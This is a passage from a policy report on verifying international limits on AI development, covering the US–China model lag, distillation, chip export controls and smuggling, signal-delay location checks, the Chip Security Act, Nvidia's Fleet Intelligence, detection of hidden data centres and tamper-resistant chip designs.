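The percentage gap between US and Chinese models on leading benchmarks can shrink while the lag in months hardly changes. As both sides approach full marks, the difference in their scores has to fall, whatever happens in harder tasks. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent by October. Any index of public results also leaves out models that developers hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

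Other features of the tests exaggerate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers cannot buy them in that form. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's attack-building tasks. For a criminal choosing between a guarded American model and an unguarded Chinese one, the practical gap is therefore smaller than the gap in scores. The Chinese models are also cheaper. AISI paid about $85 for one long run on the simulated network with either Opus model, and it estimates that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

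### Published methods, downloads and staff

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training method to itself, but the release showed other developers that the approach worked, which saved them much of the search. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, with a paper describing a training method that others could follow.

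Model weights spread even faster. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on rented servers. Once a developer publishes weights, everyone else can get them within hours, and the developer cannot take them back. Much of this spread is now from China to the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

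Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs or countries. Barnett notes that few people can currently advance the frontier. This should make it harder for a government to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed, but a few moves could also affect how fast capabilities spread. None of the lag measurements separates the effect of researchers moving from other channels, so its size in months is unknown.

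### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers can do this as ordinary customers of the stronger model, without stealing its weights. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Claude Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

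Moonshot rejects this. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both explanations could be true, since a company can improve its model's architecture and also train it on the outputs of another company's model.

If each exchange produced a thousand tokens, 200 million exchanges would yield 200 billion tokens for distillation, or about 1 per cent of the 17 trillion in the earlier example of a large training run. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it is a great deal of material for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to perform particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), saying that blocking distillation slows the smaller updates between flagship models,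 while a shortage of computing power slows the flagships themselves.

The Decoder reads Kimi K3's uneven results as support for the accusation that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyber requests, so a model trained this way would pick up general skills but not advanced cyber skills. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation. Anthropic also accuses its developer, Z.ai, of distillation, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber skills than overall. Kimi K3's weakness on cyber tasks could equally come from what Moonshot chose to train it for.

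Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies tightened their defences. The Business Times, carrying a Reuters report, cites an unnamed source who says these defences partly explain why Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its November release. SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, a South Korean broadcast report, relays an estimate from inside DeepSeek that completely blocking distillation would widen the gap with the best American models to nine months, from three to six. That estimate implies that distillation is worth three to six months. ChinaTalk estimates that all forms of imitation together are worth about seven months. All these figures come from insiders or outside guesswork, and Chinese companies have an obvious reason to understate the effect, while American companies have a reason to overstate it.

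### Chips and rented computing power

A company that cannot import the best chips can rent them abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required overseas data centres to hold a licence before providing large amounts of advanced American computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, gives the threshold as the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

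At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 750 chips perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4-Pro. A company renting just under the threshold would need about a year for one such run, with no computing power left for experiments or customers. Moonshot has been releasing a major model every six months. According to a person familiar with its operations, the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, and it does not believe that capacity inside China could make up for the loss.

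Other companies depend less on rented chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that several Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware, and he called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. In August 2025, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Chinese companies have also obtained smuggled chips through extensive networks, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which reduces the effect of restrictions on access to chips.

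### Algorithmic progress and a falling threshold

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a compute threshold goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/r^t after t years.

Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. The lowest, about 3, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied how well language models predicted text over roughly a decade. Ho (2026) later estimated about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. Scher (2025) estimates 16 to 60, based on how little compute later models needed to match a level that others had already reached.

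These estimates differ because they count different things. Measures of text prediction leave out most of what post-training adds, while measures of catching up include it, along with the gains followers get from distillation and from copying known methods. The results also depend heavily on which models one compares. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute, 21 months later, which implies that compute efficiency improved by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 equalled Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute, only three months later. That eightfold difference reflects the methods and budgets that already separated the two companies, rather than three months of progress in algorithms.

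The table applies the estimates to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The last column assumes chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Yearly factor | Compute for the same capability after three years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (today) | 10^26 | 29,000 for 100 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 for 100 days |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 134 for 100 days |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 7 for 100 days |
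| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1 for 13 days |

After three years, inspectors would still be looking for a large installation at a factor of 3 a year, but only a few racks at a factor of 6, and they would have nothing to find at a factor of 60. To keep the same capability under control, regulators would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every two years at a factor of 3, every 15 months at 6 and every seven months at 60.

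The highest rate is unlikely to last for three years under an agreement that stopped frontier training, because part of it comes from learning from stronger models, and no new ones would be trained. Barnett nevertheless thinks that restraint for more than a few months would require some limits on AI research as well as on chips. He is probably right for any factor much above 3, though limits on research would be much harder to verify than limits on chips.

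A threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute would miss many models from companies behind the frontier even now. Epoch has estimated the training compute of some leading Chinese models of 2025 and 2026, and its estimates range from about 3 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies behind the frontier have been matching the previous year's best models with a tenth of that threshold or less.

### What slows the spread

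One copy of a model needs only about a rack of chips, but serving a whole economy takes data centres full of them. A country with the model's weights but few chips could help some hackers but could not give every company a staff of AI agents. China's chip shortage therefore delays the economic and military benefits of a capability more than it delays misuse. A shortage would also slow a country that wanted to run thousands of copies to do AI research.

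A lack of know-how also slows the spread of capabilities. DeepSeek had trouble with Huawei's chips despite having excellent engineers and official encouragement to use the chips. Published papers rarely record the months of failed runs behind a result, so a newcomer without an experienced team would take longer to match it than DeepSeek or Moonshot. The measured lags are for the best followers in the world, so they are a poor guide to how long a country starting from nothing would take.

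Followers also tend to catch up when the frontier advances steadily and fall behind when it jumps. GPT-4 kept its lead over open models for more than a year. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI says its figure of a four-to-seven-month lag for open models cannot predict how soon they will match these two. Kimi K3 arrived three months later and still fell far short. However, o1-preview was also a jump, and R1 followed it within four months.

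### How many months this leaves

When followers are already working towards a capability, a verification regime can expect an open-weight or Chinese equivalent six to eight months after the capability first appears in public, but it should plan for about four. After a jump in capability that followers were not working towards, an equivalent might take a year. Tighter control of distillation and rented computing could add three to six months, if the insiders' estimates are right and the controls work.

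Some of that time passes before governments can act. CAISI took three weeks to report on GLM-5.2 after its release, and officials need further time to agree on a response. A verifier with access to models before their release would have more time, since a developer may hold a finished model for weeks or months. AISI calls the lag a preparation time for cyber defenders. Half a year is useful for patching software, but it is far too short to build an inspection system between states from scratch, which Harack and colleagues expect to take about five years.

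## Finding and counting AI chips

Governments can start counting AI chips before they agree on any inspections, because new chips pass through only a few companies on the way to their first buyer. After that first sale, the count depends on what owners report and gets less reliable with every resale.

### From the factory to the rack

TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, knows how many silicon wafers it has processed for each chip designer. Each finished processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A verifier can check TSMC's records against those of the memory suppliers. If a chip needs eight stacks and the suppliers shipped eight million, designers can have made at most a million chips. If the designers report 900,000, the verifier needs an explanation for the other 800,000 stacks. Some will be faulty or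 in storage, so the comparison gives a range, not an exact count. It also leaves out chips that Chinese factories make with Chinese memory, unless China opens its own suppliers' records.

Manufacturers' serial numbers on chips and servers make it possible to trace individual machines. In November 2026, Bloomberg found serial numbers in Chinese documents for a system at a Shanghai data centre containing 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. Three days later, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte matched the numbers to equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte's records identified the first buyer, but the company said it did not know how the system had got to Shanghai.

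A chip registry would fill this gap by listing the owner and location of every chip. Owners would have to update it whenever they sold, moved or scrapped one. The verifier could then subtract the chips at declared sites, in transit and scrapped from the number manufactured. The remainder would be an upper limit on the number in hidden sites. Public data are far from allowing this calculation. In Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips, 4.5 million have no known owner, enough to fill 45 data centres of 100,000 chips each. Most of them probably belong to ordinary buyers, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

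Sales and customs records are poor substitutes for a registry of AI chips. Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing location, which may differ from where the chips go (Tom's Hardware, *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, 2025). Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, but the published customs category covers both AI servers and cheap laptops (Tom's Hardware, *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*). The jump gives investigators a reason to look at Malaysia, but it doesn't show how many AI chips arrived or stayed there.

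At the data centre, an inspector can check a random sample of the chips listed in the registry against those in the racks. If 1 per cent of a site's 100,000 listed chips are missing, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, but if only ten are missing, the same chance takes about 26,000 checks. The inspector also has to pick chips from the racks and look them up in the registry, since a sample drawn from the registry can't reveal unlisted chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests video walkthroughs directed by an auditor as a cheaper option, but warns that operators could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

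### Chips already sold

New chips are much easier to register than chips already in use. A government can require the few manufacturers to register each chip before it leaves the factory, and a manufacturer can refuse to supply customers who break the rules. For older chips, the verifier has to ask thousands of owners to report them, and owners with something to hide are the least likely to do so. Some chips have been resold several times, and some of the companies that bought them no longer exist.

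Unregistered chips would become a smaller share of the world's stock as new chips were registered. If the stock doubled every year and every new chip were registered, unregistered chips would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three. But their number would fall only as they broke down or owners scrapped them, and better algorithms would let each of them do more. An agreement would therefore have to allow for a hidden reserve of old chips for several years, even if its registry of new ones were perfect.

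### What smuggling cases reveal

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in August 2022, and a black market followed. Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually begins with a legal import into a third country such as Malaysia. A distributor or shell company then relabels the chips and sends them on to China. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

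The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes two American cases. In 2025, federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. In 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. The largest allegations concern Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that is under criminal investigation in the United States and denies wrongdoing. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

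That figure covers everything Megaspeed is thought to have bought, and nobody has established how much of it reached China. C4ADS examined specific transactions along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025 and identified only $13.4 million of restricted processors. The Financial Times, cited by Transformer, estimated that $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in three months. Nvidia says the diversion found by authorities and journalists is insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

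Nvidia may be right about the share, but a small share can matter for verification. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its part of the server, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they could reach 10^26 operations in about four months. That would be enough to exceed the kind of threshold governments have discussed, although smuggled chips usually end up with many buyers, which makes one large run harder.

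The cases also show why a seller's own count is weak evidence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026 over the risk of diversion. Without an independent count, outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia's was accurate.

In the same month, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, told ChinaTalk that the four Asian countries had ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth among the world's importers of AI chips. Licences will give officials a record of where each shipment is supposed to go, but someone still has to check whether the chips stay there.

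### Checking location by signal delay

A verifier can check a chip's location over the internet by timing its reply to a message. The check takes four steps:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. This is a form of attestation.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the chip in question.
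4. The verifier converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If v is that speed and t the time for the round trip, the distance d between chip and server satisfies

d ≤ v·t/2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the limit is 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km. The chip is probably much closer, since cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign. If the verifier knows that signing takes at least 4 milliseconds, it can subtract that time and reduce the limit to 600 km. Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, at close to 300,000 km a second, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 1,500 km for the original 10 milliseconds.

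Suppose the chip should be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds by fibre and about 13 by radio. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and everywhere further north. The random number stops an operator from recording a reply in advance, and forwarding the message to a chip elsewhere would add to the delay.

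A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer may be in Shanghai or in Johor on a congested network. The method can confirm that a chip is near an approved place but can't prove that it is in a forbidden one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the method, describes using a dozen or more landmark servers in different places. Each fast reply confines the chip to a circle around the server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The circles have to be small close to a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would have to limit the travel time to about 1.5 milliseconds, and small variations in how long a chip takes to sign would matter.

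According to Transformer, developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. The checks work only when the chip is on and connected, so IAPS notes that they reveal little during shipping and storage, when much of the smuggling takes place. IAPS suggests using them as a first alarm, followed by a video check or a visit if a reply is late or missing. A missing reply is useful only if a registry lists the chip as one that should have replied.

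Some data centres stay off the internet for security reasons. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems for these sites that regularly confirm each other's presence. These checks would show if a system had left the group, but not where the group was, so a verifier would still need to visit occasionally.

A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing or for whom. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times, and ChinaTalk estimates that rented computing abroad supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. Any of these rented chips could pass a location check while training a model for a company that isn't allowed to buy it. Verifying a rule about training or deployment therefore also requires evidence from inside the data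 centre.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, with a House version from Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned that chips had been diverted. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from that July, gives three main options and leaves room for others:

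- Inspections: periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips.
- Company attestations: periodic certificates that all chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States that keeps continuous, secure control of them.
- Ping-based signals: delay checks with a trusted landmark server.

A certificate is only as reliable as the company that signs it, which is presumably why the draft restricts this option to companies that American courts can easily reach. Inspections are the practical choice for data centres that stay offline. CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, estimates that administering the bill would take ten extra government employees and cost $12 million up to 2031. That is enough people to process licences and reports but not to visit data centres all over the world, so exporters would have to do and pay for most of the checking.

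In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster later told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details privately with Nvidia's representatives, they said that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that reported the interview.

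Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in presenting it as feasible. But Nvidia has since required some customers to use location software, which supports his account, at least for Nvidia's recent chips. The association represents many manufacturers, and a method that works on Nvidia's chips may be untested on other companies' chips.

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that ping-based signals were the cheapest of the three options, according to Infobae. This is plausible because, once the software exists, checking another thousand chips costs little, whereas each inspection needs staff and travel. MIT Technology Review also considers signals the hardest option to evade. That might not hold against a state, which could put far more effort into extracting a chip's key than a smuggler would.

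Another objection, made in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, is that location features would give attackers new ways into the systems that depend on the chips. In reply, *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the bill, says that the bill forbids kill switches (features that would let someone disable a chip remotely). But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring such features, so a manufacturer could still add them. The security risk depends on the design, since software that only signs a short message exposes much less than software that can change how the chip works.

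By 4 December 2026, Congress was close to passing the act. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, and that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had given it on 3 December. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would only help officials locate chips. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to confirm they have a valid licence before operating.

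### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers software that could meet part of such a requirement. It announced the tool, later named Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators. The operator installs a small program on its servers. The program reports to Nvidia's cloud service on power use, temperature, memory traffic, errors and how busy each chip is. It also records which chips and software versions are present. Nvidia said at the time that the program could only read data, and that Nvidia's chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches.

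Once a day or on request, the service also checks that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. The chip signs a set of measurements, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values. Nvidia supports this check on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Hopper chips can still report their condition, but the assurance that the report is accurate comes from the operator's own software. Since others have demonstrated location checks on H100s, Nvidia's choice of what to support may explain the gap more than the hardware does.

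Nvidia's technical description doesn't explain how the tool establishes location. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* cites unnamed sources saying that the software would use signal delay to indicate the country a chip was in. Knowing the country would be enough for many export cases, but not for identifying the building.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had previously required the software only for companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status,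 and it had not automatically received location data from every user.

The tool covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, or about 0.5 per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide count. The new duty should raise that share, but it applies only to neoclouds, not to companies that buy chips for their own use or buy them second-hand. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the duty or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

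The larger problem for a verifier is that Nvidia runs the service, checks the signatures and earns money from the customers it checks. An American regulator has legal power over Nvidia, but China, or any other state that suspected the company of helping the US government, would have little reason to trust its records. An agreement between states would need landmark servers and a registry that both sides could examine.

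### Searching for hidden data centres

If chips never respond, the verifier has to find the building that houses them. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. In the table, each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts. The last column allows for algorithms becoming six times more efficient each year for three years, which would cut the operations needed from 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^23.

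| Chips | Power | Homes with the same demand | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time for the same capability in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 125,000 | 29 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 12,500 | 10 months | 32 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1,250 | 8 years | 13 days |
| 100 | 150 kW | 125 | 79 years | 4 months |

A site of 100,000 chips needs a substation, heavy power lines and rows of cooling equipment. Satellite pictures can show all of these, often during construction, months before any chips are running. Thermal images can show whether the cooling equipment is running, but their detail varies. The public Landsat satellites measure heat in squares about 100 metres across, which is good enough for a large campus but blurs a small building into its surroundings. An operator could also put a data centre next to a steelworks or a power station, where extra heat and power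 lines would attract less attention.

Electricity records, where the verifier can get them, help with finding and counting chips. On 1 December 2026, Congress passed a permitting bill that requires American data centres to report their energy use to a federal agency, according to Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk*. A verifier could compare these reports with the registry. If a site listed 10,000 chips but used 30 megawatts, twice the figure in the table, the operator would have to explain the difference. A hidden site would file no report, so the verifier would need the utility's records of large customers. A site with its own generators might not appear in those records either.

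Purchases of other equipment can also help reveal a data centre. Besides chips, a data centre needs transformers, cooling machines, backup generators and fast network equipment, and the largest transformers come from few manufacturers, with long waiting lists. An order for 150 megawatts of such equipment from a company with no known project would stand out, but an order for 1.5 megawatts would look like one from any hospital or office block.

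False alarms make small hidden data centres much harder to find. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that use about as much power as a hidden data centre would, and five of them are hidden data centres. If a screening method flags 90 per cent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, it will produce four or five correct alarms and about 200 false ones. Inspectors could visit all the flagged buildings if they had the right to enter. If the hidden data centres were a tenth of the size, there might be 100,000 buildings with similar power use and 2,000 false alarms, and the method would probably also miss more of the real sites.

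Outside observers therefore have a good chance of finding a site of 100,000 chips but a poor chance of finding one of 1,000. For sites between those sizes, the chance depends largely on how open the country is and whether the operator expects a search. A good registry would show roughly how many chips are missing, so the verifier would know what size of building to look for. If the missing chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse, a tip from someone who works there is likely to help more than another satellite image.

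## Security features built into AI chips

A verifier that knows where an operator's chips are still has to find out what they compute, and the chips could supply some of the evidence. Current chips can sign a report of the software they have loaded, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses such reports to check that a chip is genuine. But manufacturers designed these features to protect cloud customers, and a government that distrusts the chip's owner needs more than they provide.

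### From a secret key to a signed report

A signed report is the result of five steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip and keeps a matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the secret key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) carries the manufacturer's signature, and refuses to load anything else. Engineers call this secure boot.
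3. The chip measures the software it loads by computing a hash, or fingerprint, of it.
4. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hashes. The result is an attestation.
5. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the hashes match software it has approved.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine chip started with approved software, but that software may still have flaws. For example, an operator might reinstall an old version that has a known weakness but still carries a valid signature. Many chips therefore store a minimum version number and reject anything older.

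Each step depends on the ones before it. Someone who extracted the secret key could sign any report they liked, and someone who defeated secure boot could load software that reported false hashes. The manufacturer normally decides which firmware to approve, but Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could do this instead if it doesn't trust the manufacturer.

### What today's chips protect

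Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation chip, offers a trusted execution environment called Confidential Computing. A hospital that rents an H100 can check the chip's attestation before sending any patient records. The chip then encrypts data going to and from the main processor, so the cloud company's staff cannot read it.

In this example, the hospital wants the protection to work, and the cloud company would lose customers by breaking it. An operator hiding a training run wants the protection to fail and has the chips in its own building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a RAND report that says the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

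The owner can also leave the feature off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that a trusted execution environment makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop a developer from running other software that keeps no records. An attestation covers only the chips that produce it. It may confirm that one chip loaded a certain training program, but the operator could have continued training the model elsewhere.

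Scale was another limit when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. Nvidia's early version worked within a single server, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips in many servers. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation, Blackwell, would support protected work across several chips. That would remove an important technical barrier, but the owner would still have physical access and could turn the feature off.

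The security record of such features is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments and related features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. However, fully updated iPhones have become much harder to hack since the early 2010s, which suggests that a company can greatly improve its security by making it a priority.

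### Logging work for later checks

A chip that can sign its software can also sign a record of its work. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that have been building such records with existing hardware. Keys in the server's main processor and the AI chip sign a list of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data added later. An auditor who receives the full log can check it against the signatures.

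Another method is to take snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments and store only their hashes. In a later audit, the operator has to produce snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The auditor can then re-run part of the work to test the explanation.

The operator would hold the snapshots, since they contain its model. The hashes could stay in secure memory on the chip or go to a server that the verifier trusts. The server is safer for the verifier, because an operator could destroy a chip and claim that it had failed. The operator would give up little secrecy by sending the hashes, since they don't disclose the weights.

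A log also has to be complete, because an operator could otherwise record its permitted work and leave out the rest. Baker and colleagues propose permanent secure boot with firmware that always keeps records. The verifier could then compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done in the same period. For a site running 100,000 chips for a 30-day month, the records should cover 720 hours per chip, including idle time. If they covered only 670, the missing 50 hours per chip would be enough for 7.2 × 10^24 operations across the site, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. That is about three-quarters of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

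### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Today's chips were not designed to be secure against a hostile owner, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding parts that are. The design, called FlexHEG, puts an AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a small second processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the enclosure pass through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign them.

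For each piece of work, the guarantee processor issues a signed receipt that records the inputs, the outputs and the amount of computation used. The processors can combine their receipts without showing them to anyone. If three groups of chips contributed 2 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations to a model, the total is 8 × 10^25, and the verifier needs to be told only that the model took less than 10^26. If the receipts account for all of a site's capacity, they could also show that no larger run took place there.

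The enclosure stops the owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. A fine electrical mesh in its walls would give different readings if somebody cut or drilled through it. For checking past work, tampering only has to leave evidence that an inspector can find. For a promise about future work, evidence is not enough, because an operator could break the enclosure openly and then use the chip as it liked. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to erase the chip's keys or permanently disable the chip as soon as it detected tampering.

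Such an enclosure is hard to build around an AI chip. One of Nvidia's B200 chips gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without leaving an opening for tools. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to cool and quicker to design, but a single breach would expose many chips, and technicians could not replace a failed chip without opening it. Encryption also takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's capacity for traffic to the wider network and 3 per cent for the faster links between neighbouring chips. They see the network card as a promising place for the guarantee processor, because operators can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. (Baker and colleagues class this version as a network tap.)

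FlexHEG is "flexible" because its rules can change. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only with signatures from parties chosen in advance, which could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states. To stop owners from keeping old rules, the processor could block the chip unless it received an update every three months or so. States could also use FlexHEG only for verification, with the processor reporting on the chip's work but never blocking it.

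David Dalrymple, who came up with the idea, originally wanted the chips to enforce agreed rules without reporting anything. The rules would have prevented future updates from adding surveillance. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible for early versions, because somebody would have to define "surveillance" precisely enough for a processor to detect it, in software that nobody could correct later.

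Even a perfect guarantee processor can monitor only the computation, which is the same whether someone using a model to find software flaws plans to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also keep each model below the limit and combine several into a larger system outside the enclosures. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, so lowering the limit could partly compensate.

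### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a simpler way to control a chip. The chip stores the public key of a licensing authority and works only while it has a valid licence signed by that authority. The licence can expire on a set date or after a set amount of computation. The chip then stops unless the licence is renewed, so an owner can't keep it running by blocking messages from the authority, as they could if the authority had to send a signal to stop it.

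Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, proposed time-limited licences to prevent smuggling, along with international cooperation on licensing. Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist, has designed computer chips. Reuters reported that he wanted regulators to write rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. If licences lasted three months, a smuggled chip would be useless within three months of its last renewal.

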